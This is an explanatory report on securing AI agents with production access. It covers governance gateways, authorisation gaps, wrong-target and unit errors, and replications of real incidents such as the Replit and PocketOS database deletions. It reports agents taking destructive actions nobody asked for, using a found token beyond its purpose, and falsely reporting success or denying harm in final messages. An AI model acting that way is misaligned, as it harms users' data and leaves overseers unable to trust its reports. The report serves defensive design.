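# Threat model for AI agents with production access: agent errors, requester self-authorisation, and stolen sessions or tokens

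## How an agent's request reaches a production system, and three ways it goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Companies now let agents issue refunds, alter databases and deploy code in production, the live systems and data that customers and the business depend on. Mistakes there cost money or destroy records, so companies place a governance layer between the agent and production. This layer is a set of checks outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may run and records the action.

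A threat model describes how a system can be harmed and which assumption fails in each case. For an agent with production access, three sources of failure matter most. The agent can get a value or an identifier wrong, the person prompting the agent can authorise their own request, and someone with a stolen session or token (the data that keeps a person or program logged in) can use whatever access the agent has.

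In the invented example used throughout, a retailer's support staff work with an agent that can issue refunds. Staff may refund up to $500 alone, and a second person, the approver, must release anything larger. A customer's kettle has arrived broken, and an employee types a request to refund $120.00 on order 48213.

### The path of one refund

The refund follows a loop that *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents in general. The paper applies existing login and access standards to agents. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and does not yet have the authority of a standard. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

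The path starts before the prompt, when the employee logs in. The browser then holds a session, usually a cookie or token that stands in for the login on every later request. The identity in use is the employee's own. So far, only the login system has made a decision, which is that this browser belongs to this employee. It may have made that decision hours earlier, and the decision did not involve refunds.

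The prompt goes to the harness, the software that passes on the model's tool calls and returns the results. The harness runs under a separate identity from the requester's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, distinguishes the workforce identity of the person behind a task from the workload identity of the program carrying it out. The harness gathers the prompt, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the record of order 48213, and sends all of it to the model.

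The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with named arguments. Here the operation is a refund, and the arguments are the order (48213), the amount (120.00) and the destination (the original card). The model chose these arguments, but it should hold no credential for the payment system. Kasselman and colleagues make this a firm requirement, because injected text could otherwise trick a model into using or disclosing a credential. The tool call is therefore a proposal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also treat it as one in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, and write that the surrounding system must still establish who is acting, decide whether the action is allowed, enforce the decision and record it.

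The harness passes the call, along with an access token, to the gateway, the component of the governance layer that holds the credentials for the target system and sends it permitted actions. Under OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard for delegated access, one field of the token can name the agent and another the person it is acting for. Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving server to use both names when deciding whether to allow a call. The gateway then checks the agent, the employee and the exact request against the policy the company set, including whether the employee has a support role and whether $120.00 is within the $500 limit.

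A request could change after it passes a check but before it runs. To prevent this, *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, requires the enforcing component to freeze the complete request before checking it, including the recipient and any arguments that affect its scope. The component must then execute that same frozen request.

Once the request has passed, the gateway uses its own credential to contact the payment system. The payment system authenticates the gateway, applies any rules of its own and sends the money. The result travels back through the harness to the model, which either makes another call or tells the employee that the refund has gone out.

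The employee asked for the refund, the model chose its details, the gateway held the credential, and the payment system acted. Surapani and colleagues trace an old security problem, the confused deputy, to this kind of separation. A confused deputy is an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Unless the gateway passes along the employee's identity, the payment system receives only a request from a trusted gateway and can't easily detect the problem.

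This arrangement also depends on the gateway being the agent's only route to the production system. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected an external gateway to two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. At the retailer, the equivalent would be a payment password stored in a file the agent can read.

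### What a valid credential leaves open

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. In the kettle refund, authentication covers the employee's login, the agent's workload identity and the gateway's credential at the payment system. Authorisation is the decision that this employee, through this agent, may send $120.00 back to this customer.

Credentials do carry some authorisation, but it is usually coarse. An OAuth token lists scopes, which are named permissions, and Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending email does not encode the recipient, the content or the task. A scope for issuing refunds would similarly cover order 48213 and every other order, whether the refund was $120 or $12,000. A valid token shows that an issuer earlier allowed its holder to perform a class of operations, but it does not record whether anyone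 agreed to this particular refund.

OpenAI describes a case in which every technical component permits a payment, but the company has not authorised the commitment it involves. An agent that processes invoices discovers that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

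The same gap exists when the agent has a real approval. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent with approval to drain a test server (take it out of active service). The agent submits that permission with a production database server as the target. Its identity and permission are both genuine, so only comparing the approved request with the submitted one exposes the switch. A mismatch can also happen without an attacker. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) includes a simpler case, in which a model writes a plausible update to a different record from the one the user named.

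There is no settled way to close this gap, and in February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked industry for help. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists among its open questions how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation when it works on someone else's behalf.

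### Three refunds that should not go out

Suppose the retailer's order database stores money in cents, so the record for order 48213 shows a total of 12000, but the refund tool takes amounts in dollars. If the model copies the number unchanged, the tool call specifies a refund of $12,000. The model might instead get the amount right but swap two digits of the order number, sending the $120.00 to whoever placed order 48231. In both cases, the employee is genuine and was entitled to make the refund they asked for, but it is wrong to assume that the tool call matches their request.

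On another day, an employee asks the agent to refund $900 on their own order. Because the amount is large, the agent's chat window shows a "confirm" button, and the employee clicks it. This time the call matches the request exactly, and the session belongs to the person using it, but nobody entitled to authorise the refund has done so. The company's rule requires authorisation from a second person, a control known as separation of duties, and the employee confirmed their own request. Kasselman and colleagues say that an agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. Similarly, He and Yu apply this reasoning to an agent that attaches "approved=true" to its call, since the agent can write that whether or not anyone approved anything.

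An intruder steals an employee's session and asks the agent to refund $450 to a new card. The agent does exactly what the prompt says. The employee could refund that amount alone, so the rules don't require an approver. The false assumption is that the requester is the employee named in the session.

| What happened | Call that reaches the payment system | Effect of the $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
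| The agent read cents as dollars | $12,000.00 on order 48213 | Holds the refund, because the error happens to be large |
| The agent swapped two digits | $120.00 on order 48231 | None |
| The employee confirmed their own request | $900.00 on the employee's order, marked as approved | Holds the refund until an approval arrives, and the employee's click passes for one |
| An intruder used an employee's session | $450.00 to a new card | None |

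All four calls can be well formed, and all come from a gateway that the payment system trusts. The payment system may still catch some of them. For example, a rule against refunding more than the customer paid would stop the $12,000 refund, but not a $900 refund on a $900 order that the wrong person approved.

A check built for one of these failures does not carry over to the others. Comparing the call with the prompt would catch the swapped digits, but the intruder's call matches the intruder's prompt. Asking for a new login might stop the intruder, but it would not stop the employee with the $900 order. Designers of governance layers acknowledge similar limits. Kodathala's gateway requires a cryptographic signature on every user message, which ties each action to a verified person, but Kodathala lists destructive actions by people permitted to take them as out of scope. He and Yu built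 a gateway that releases only the exact request a grant covers. Under a deliberately permissive policy, it authorised a harmful change because the policy allowed it.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

Writing the rule into the system prompt (never refund more than $500 without approval from a second person) would be simpler, but the instruction can't block a $900 refund if the model produces one. The model will often follow the instruction, which it receives as text alongside the order record and whatever the requester has typed. Silverlock argues that a rule isn't a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

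How often models break such rules depends heavily on the circumstances. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as those without. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. Across all the wordings and levels of fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the weakest model to 89.5% for the strongest.

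Ordinary office pressure reduced compliance further. Okamoto and colleagues stated the regulation as a fact instead of a command, described a small and unlikely fine, and had the employee cite a deadline. Every model's compliance fell to 9% or below. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asked brought one model back to 100%, while the other eleven reached between 0% and 45%. Putting a manager's blanket permission in the prompt also cut compliance, which fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level. A support employee dealing with an angry customer could write much the same things without bad intent.

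Ten of those twelve models had openly available weights, and none was a leading model of late 2026. Better models may well follow rules more faithfully. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated trading business, with fines for selling without the required approvals. They associate compliance violations with the weaker performers. That is a good reason to choose a model carefully, but a better model only makes violations less likely, and how likely they are can change whenever the retailer changes models. The retailer still needs a firm limit on what the agent can do.

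Even a perfectly obedient model can only apply a rule to facts it has. For *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) wrote 60 risky office tasks in which the deciding fact was missing from everything the model could read. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but a harmless-looking file in the folder is restricted to managers and human resources staff. Five models broke policy in 95.3% of these cases. Adding the general rules to the prompt reduced the figure to 40.7%, or 122 of 300 runs. The retailer's agent would have the same problem with a rule against employees refunding their own orders. It could not apply the rule unless something told it that the customer account on the order belonged to the employee.

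With a limit at the gateway, a refund above $500 is not sent without valid approval from a second person, whatever text the model has read or produced. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises companies to enforce payment thresholds as close as possible to the payment itself, while using instructions to guide the model's judgement. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds a less rigid outside check, in which a second language model reads the conversation and checks the agent's actions against company policy. In simulated airline customer service, this raised the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points across three agents. The second model can weigh circumstances that a fixed threshold ignores, but it can also misjudge them.

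Kodathala measured how much protection a gateway that applies a fixed check adds. Fifteen models faced eight attacks, drawn from real incidents, in which text in the agent's context falsely claimed authority. Among the fully evaluated models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. In a separate test on simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that the agents attempted for the attackers, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time recipient.

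## How agents act on the wrong value or the wrong target

A limit at the gateway stops a $12,000 refund, but it lets through a $120.00 refund to the wrong customer because the call uses the right tool, a plausible amount and a real order number. Errors like this can start when the model misreads a unit, picks the wrong record or guesses a missing value. They can also start outside the model, when a record changes while the model is working or software alters the call after the model has written it.

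Choosing the tool is now the easier part of an agent's job. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that agents pick functions well for single requests but perform much worse once a task takes several turns. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested agents in a simulated company and identified supplying the right arguments as one of the agents' main remaining weaknesses.

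### Values the model gets wrong

The retailer's confusion of cents and dollars is possible because an amount of 12000 is valid in either unit, so the model has to connect the number with a field description elsewhere in its context. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) gives small examples of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failing to make that connection. A user asked for a five-pound bag of rice, and the model entered 5 in a field that counts items. Another tool expected centuries by their usual number (18 for the 1700s), and the model entered 16 for the 17th century. Both calls would pass a check that tests only for a whole number.

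Current models seem less prone to this, at least in one case. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet mistakenly sent tokens worth about $441,000 after getting the unit of an amount wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this and many other reported incidents offline and ran new agents on them. None of five current models repeated the transfer, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, also avoided it in 60 further sessions. A small model from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it.

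A model can understand every field and still pick the wrong record. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define this failure as calling the correct tool on the wrong target. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing one of several people called Alex or rescheduling one of several launch meetings. No model chose the wrong tool, but agents acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs under the four methods that required them to act.

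Those errors came from a few kinds of task. When the right calendar event depended on a date or on which item was the most recent, agents acting directly chose the wrong one every time. They made no errors on near-duplicate records or on customer accounts with similar names. Part of the total comes from requests that had no single right answer, such as deleting an old launch plan when several existed. Suresh Babu and Indukuri counted any deletion there as an error, because the agent should have asked. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would err on a normal working day, but the results suggest that "the customer's latest order" is a riskier instruction than an order number. Agents that could defer or ask made no wrong-target errors, though they completed less than a third of the tasks.

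Some requests leave out a value that the tool requires. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, accepts several responses, including asking the user, applying a reasonable default and inferring the value from context. It treats an invented value or an unexplained assumption as a failure. The difference between an acceptable inference and a failure can be small. If an employee writes "refund the kettle" without an amount, inferring the full price is sensible if the kettle is broken but wrong if only the lid is missing.

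Older models tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them, according to a 2024 finding cited by Albayaydh and colleagues. Results were different in *System 1 agents* (2026), which compared several kinds of agent on 174 requests that lacked a required value. The correct response was to choose the right tool, fill in the values the user had given and report the missing one. Agents built on language models did this in at most 5.7% of cases. They declined 41.4% to 97.4% of the requests, depending on the agent, which wastes the employee's time but does not send money to anyone.

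A tool that returns nothing usable creates the same gap mid-task. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents that state values a tool never returned or read missing data as zero or "none". Suppose the retailer's refund history fails to load and the agent takes the empty reply to mean that nobody has refunded the kettle yet. The agent could then refund it a second time, even with every argument in the refund call correct.

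### Commands that do not name their target

A refund call contains the order number, but in software work, a configuration file often determines what a command affects. For example, `make test` runs a project's tests but doesn't specify a database, so if the project's settings point to production, the tests run against production. An agent that runs this command is guessing which environment the tests will use, even if the model's text never mentions an environment.

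Wang and colleagues rebuilt several incidents of this kind. In one, a cleanup script reached the user's home directory. GPT-5.6-luna caused the loss in all 30 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 without it. In a case from DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes the cloud resources listed in a state file, and removed the production systems. In their replication, the researchers traced the error to an old state file. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI avoided the error in three sessions each.

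Claude Code and Codex CLI both failed a different replication, which involved Apple's iCloud storage. When a computer moves a file's contents to iCloud, it can leave an empty placeholder on the disk. The agent in the original incident reorganised a folder by copying the placeholders and deleting the originals, which destroyed the documents. Both products repeated this in every session. The placeholders passed the user's own check, so the check did not expose the problem. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make this mistake.

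### Data that changes while the agent is working

An agent takes some time to generate its next step after reading a record. If a colleague refunds the kettle during that interval, the agent's call, which was correct for the order it read, is now wrong. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents and collects 66 tasks in which one step reads something and a later step relies on it. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the flaw appeared in 12% of executed runs on those tasks, and three combined fixes reduced this to 8%.

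*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes browser agents that look at a page, run the model and then click. The page can change while the model runs, and the click lands on whatever is there by then, because the browser doesn't check that the page is still the version the model was given.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) staged such changes for 16 infrastructure operations, including restarting jobs and deleting files. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is ready for use. Another process then marks the validation as failed, but the agent promotes the snapshot anyway. Models that never declined to act caused an unsafe result in 41.7% of decisions. That figure depends largely on which scenarios the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often such collisions occur in a real company.

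Most of the models in the experiment were small, and they attached high confidence to nearly all of their proposals. Their confidence did not usefully distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones. A 31-billion-parameter model did no better. This is expected, because the model had no way to see the change. A separate check just before the write did not help when the change arrived between the check and the write. In scripted tests on a real database, writes with this separate check and writes with no check each produced unsafe results in 45.5% of cases.

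Zheng and colleagues also found a copying error inside a safeguard. Many databases attach a version number to each record and reject a write if the number has changed since the record was read. When Phi-4-mini had to supply the number it had read, it gave a different one in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, and the unsafe write went through. In the same tests, no unsafe write went through when the surrounding software stored the number instead of relying on the model to copy it.

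### Calls that change on the way to the program

Even a correct call can reach the program in a different form. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shell calls, in which an agent sends the operating system a command as a line of text. The harness packages the text, a wrapper passes it to a shell, and the shell splits it into arguments for the program. Each stage reads the text again and can remove or reinterpret characters. For example, a program that should receive `console.log("test")` may receive `console.log(test)`, which means something else.

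The researchers collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions with Claude Code and Codex, run by six developers at one company over 11 weeks. All the calls ran on Windows, through either Git Bash or Windows PowerShell 5.1. To replay the calls without executing them, the researchers substituted a program that only reported what it received. They used the rules of the program it replaced to decide whether the meaning had changed, so harmless differences in punctuation did not count.

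Yang and colleagues focused on "exposed" calls, whose text contains something that the path might alter. A Git Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, a block of embedded multi-line text or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes another program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or a space. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls (12.0%). Across both shells, 1,199 of 11,982 exposed calls changed. Those changed calls make up about 2.5% of all collected calls, but the true share is probably higher because the replay used the shortest wrapper that the harness generates.

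Most of the changed Bash calls lost backslashes, which commands use in file paths and search patterns. Of the 663 such calls that ran before the researchers added a fix, 535 carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. Very long commands lost their endings and failed visibly.

The 12.0% figure applies to one particular setting. Two outside developers on Windows had far fewer changes, in 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 exposed calls. On Linux, more than 160,000 commands that the harness passed to the shell as a single argument all arrived intact. Harnesses that type commands into a terminal or rewrite them first did alter some. The retailer's refund tool is safer because it takes named arguments and avoids the shell, but one of four such tool servers still altered a test value on Windows, and one did so on Linux.

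When an altered call fails, the log makes the model look responsible because it shows the command as the model wrote it, followed by a syntax error, and omits the text that the program received. Of 426 calls that ended in such an error, Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the path and 84 to the model. They also asked a language model to identify the cause of 102 failures that people had labelled. It attributed 97 of them to the agent's model, although the path had caused 56 of the 102. They used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, but a stronger one would have the same incomplete log.

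In one test, 13 models had to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks, using a launch method that the researchers knew would alter the message. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success even though the task had failed.

A governance layer that approves the model's text may therefore approve something other than what runs. Silverlock's rule that the enforcing component must execute the exact request it checked does not help if a later wrapper changes the text. Yang and colleagues fixed this by sending commands in a form the wrapper does not reinterpret, such as a file, and by refusing any command that could not arrive intact. With the agents' recorded actions held fixed, the fix made 137 of 173 failed tasks that contained an altered call succeed.

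### How one wrong argument affects the rest of a task

An agent that notices a strange result can correct its call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how often agents do this by having the same model attempt the same task twice, with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run, Gurram intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London or a different patient's identifier. The agent then received a normal-looking result for the wrong city or patient.

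Replacing the right argument in a tool call with a wrong one raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models. In the 376 pairs in which the tool calls ran without a technical error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents seldom recovered. Across all pairs, the replacement turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

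These figures do not describe today's agents. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the harness was minimal. It listed the available tools but not their parameters. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. This helps explain why more than half the outcomes were wrong even without interference. The experiment is useful as evidence of how an error spreads, because a wrong but valid argument produces a valid result, which gives the agent little reason to check it.

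Reviewers can also miss the error. Three language models graded the same runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task, and together they found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. They marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong in both conditions. They also could not tell from the descriptions whether a reported temperature was the one the tool had returned for the right city.

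### Testing the causes of real incidents

To learn which of these errors do damage outside the laboratory, Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used language-model agents for much of the searching and labelling, and checked the reports against the most detailed sources available. They kept 199 in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Somebody suffered real harm in 72 of these, and most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products.

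No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 harmful incidents. The most common cause was a wrong target, with 23 incidents. Another 21 came from unchecked authority, where the agent did roughly what someone had asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. Only two involved prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Data loss was the most frequent harm, with 32 cases.

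The catalogue depends on what people choose to report, and a deleted database attracts more attention than a refund to the wrong customer. Of the 25 wrong-target incidents among the full 199, 21 involved coding agents and one involved payments or trading. The labels are also approximate. A second model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and agreed on the cause in 55. The difference between 23 and 21 therefore means little. The large share of incidents without an attacker is a more reliable finding, because the two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases.

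A report may still blame the wrong thing, so Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Nearly all of them had a matched control, a copy that kept the task and removed only the hazard that the report blamed. For each model, the researchers estimated this difference:

Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

The researchers set the hazard themselves, so if the two copies differ in nothing else, a difference in harm shows the hazard's effect. An ordinary program checked the files, database rows, payments and messages left at the end of each session for harm.

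The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. In the ten wrong-target replications, agents caused harm in 17% to 21% of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the control sessions.

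These rates don't show how often agents fail at work, because every incident session contained a trap based on a reported failure. They also average over very different situations. Of the 108 replications, all five models caused harm in 18, and none did in 51. The choice of replication explained 75% of the variation in harm, and the choice of model explained 2%. The researchers say they reproduced 89% of the replications, but that figure includes later runs with older models, more turns or product details missing from the first version. In the main runs, at least one model caused harm in 57 of the 108.

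Newer models and finished products caused harm less often in the tests that included them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Codex CLI and Claude Code each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions on ten replications of destructive actions. All of that harm came from the iCloud placeholders.

### Warnings, confirmation and other defences

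The researchers next took replications that a model had already failed repeatedly and changed one element at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, added after every tool output, reduced harm for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with this warning, and the other models in up to 62%. A note that gave only the fact, without the consequence, was less effective, leaving harm at 58% to 82%. A neutral note of the same length left it at 83% to 98%, and repeating the rule in the user's message left it at 67% to 80%.

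The writer of such a warning has to know about the hazard, as the researchers did. A company that knows its tests delete production data can usually separate the databases instead. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company cannot remove, or that software can detect automatically and report in the tool's output.

Agents sometimes take a harmful step after a tool output has revealed the hazard. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent's text did not name the hazard before the harmful step in any of the 164. In a separate analysis of 208 harmful sessions across all five models, a warning immediately before the harmful step did not reliably prevent it in 42. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these.

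Wang and colleagues also tested defences from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. For some of these defences, they wrote a second version of the replication that reached the same harmful result in a different form. For example, one check blocked access to listed web paths, and the second version placed the data at an unlisted path. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

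| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after the action changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

The rows cover different sets of replications, so they do not rank the defences precisely. But they show that a check that recognises only one form of an action can become much less effective when the form changes.

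The perfect score for confirmation may not hold with real employees, because the simulated user always approved only actions that the task had asked for. A real employee may click through a long series of prompts, or approve a harmless-sounding request, such as running a project's tests, whose wording does not reveal the target. GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation.

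### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a service where people build software with an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Wang and colleagues, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The public report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site.

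The replication builds that explanation into an ordinary repair task. A user reports that the search for executives is broken in a demonstration application, and the system prompt declares a code freeze. According to the project's documentation, preview, test and production all use the same database. An agent that fixes the search is likely to run the tests, but the test setup recreates the executives table, which wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

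Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, while none of the 15 control sessions lost any. This supports the report's explanation, but the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna caused no loss in 60 repeated sessions. Codex CLI and Claude Code caused none in three sessions each, because they asked for permission under the freeze. The researchers did not have Replit's logs, so their test shows that a shared database can lead to this loss, but not exactly what the original agent did.

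Replit (2025) announced in October that it would keep deleted databases for seven days. That helps when an agent deletes a whole database, but it may not help when a test wipes the rows of a database that still exists, as in the replication.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to.

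The agent needed an API token, which lets a program send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens had no such limits, so this one could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request containing the token and a volume's identifier, and Railway's API accepted it without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Crane writes that the backups stored on it were lost too.

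PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account of how the request succeeded matches Crane's. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that the API had always carried out any request from an authenticated caller, and that automated deployment scripts relied on this. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the database with all the customer's data. It then extended the 48-hour window to API deletions, a change that Railway (2026) announced on 1 May. Tom's Hardware reports that the company was also reconsidering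 how finely it divides token permissions.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This reply is not evidence of the cause, because a language model asked about an earlier action can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it reflects what led to that action. Wang and colleagues excluded agents' accounts from their evidence for this reason. In their tests, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

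The request and the token's permissions are better evidence, and they show that an agent working in staging could delete a production volume with a credential meant for web domains. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane emphasised the surrounding systems more than the model. Apart from the agent's reply, Crane's post does not explain how the task led to that volume. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or both environments may have used the same volume. In either case, a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion.

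## Checks that catch a wrong value before it takes effect

A format check compares a call with the tool's schema, which lists the tool's fields and the type of value each one holds. It catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but both of the retailer's mistaken refunds have the right format. Order 48231 also exists, and $12,000 is a valid amount of money.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent systems, separates checking whether a program can interpret the fields from checking whether the things they name exist. Even a check on meaning can miss many errors. *Gecko* (2026) found every format error in a set of test calls but only 60% to 70% of the errors in meaning, although it gave a language model the tool description, the user's task and the proposed values.

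Checking that a named thing exists is fast and accurate. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks whether the files and software modules named in a coding agent's call exist before the call runs. In 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, and it caught about 72% of the faulty calls, judging by the reported scores. The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and agents corrected about 95% of the calls they were warned about. However, the program detects only calls that cannot run as intended. A mistaken refund on order 48231 would still run, so catching it requires a fact about that particular refund.

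### Looking up the record on the server

The gateway can look up the order itself and check whether the customer who paid is the one who opened the support ticket. For order 48231 these are different people, so the gateway refuses the refund. This check works only if the customer number on the ticket did not come from the model. If the model fills in both the order number and the customer number, it could copy both from the wrong order, and they would match.

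Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gateway that takes a snapshot of the real database before each call. One of its retail rules requires the order to belong to the logged-in customer. They tested it with five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. It stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of them involving something the customer did not own, and let through no call that the rules forbid.

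The 1,702 calls overstate the harm prevented, because they include repeated attempts and hundreds of calls to tools the agent did not have. The runs without the gateway are a better guide. In those, at least 33 forbidden calls changed data, across 28 of 1,390 sessions. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gateway and 70.9% with a gateway that explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gateway returned only a notice that the call had not run, agents completed 68.9%.

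Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and proved that the gateway decides exactly as the rules specify. The proof does not show that the rules are right or that the database is accurate. If the ticket has the wrong customer, the comparison will approve the wrong refund.

The gateway can also look up which environments use a storage volume before an agent deletes it. At PocketOS, checking only that the volume existed would not have helped. For a command such as `make test`, the gateway would have to work out which database the project's settings select, so it is simpler to run tests on a machine that cannot connect to production.

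### Tracing each value to its source

A refund tool can refuse any order number that the agent did not get from a lookup during the same task. The gateway keeps a list of the orders it has returned, so if the model swaps two digits and produces 48231, that number is not on the list. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a broader check that looks first for an exact match in the user's input or an earlier tool result, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If neither search finds the origin of a value that determines what the agent may affect, the software treats that value as untrusted.

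The list does not help if a search returned several orders and the model chose the wrong one. A lookup can also return several identifiers for the same thing. *From State to Action* (2026) gives an example in which a user chooses a museum from search results. The agent picks the right museum and tool but passes the identifier `museum_001` to a field that needs the museum's identifier in Wikidata, a public database. The gateway should therefore record what kind of identifier each value is, as well as where it came from.

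A refusal can also lead the agent to make another mistake. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that searched for an incident report using the wrong identifier format, found nothing and created a new report instead of updating the existing one. If the retailer blocks a refund on an unknown order, it should also check whether the agent could instead issue store credit to the same wrong customer.

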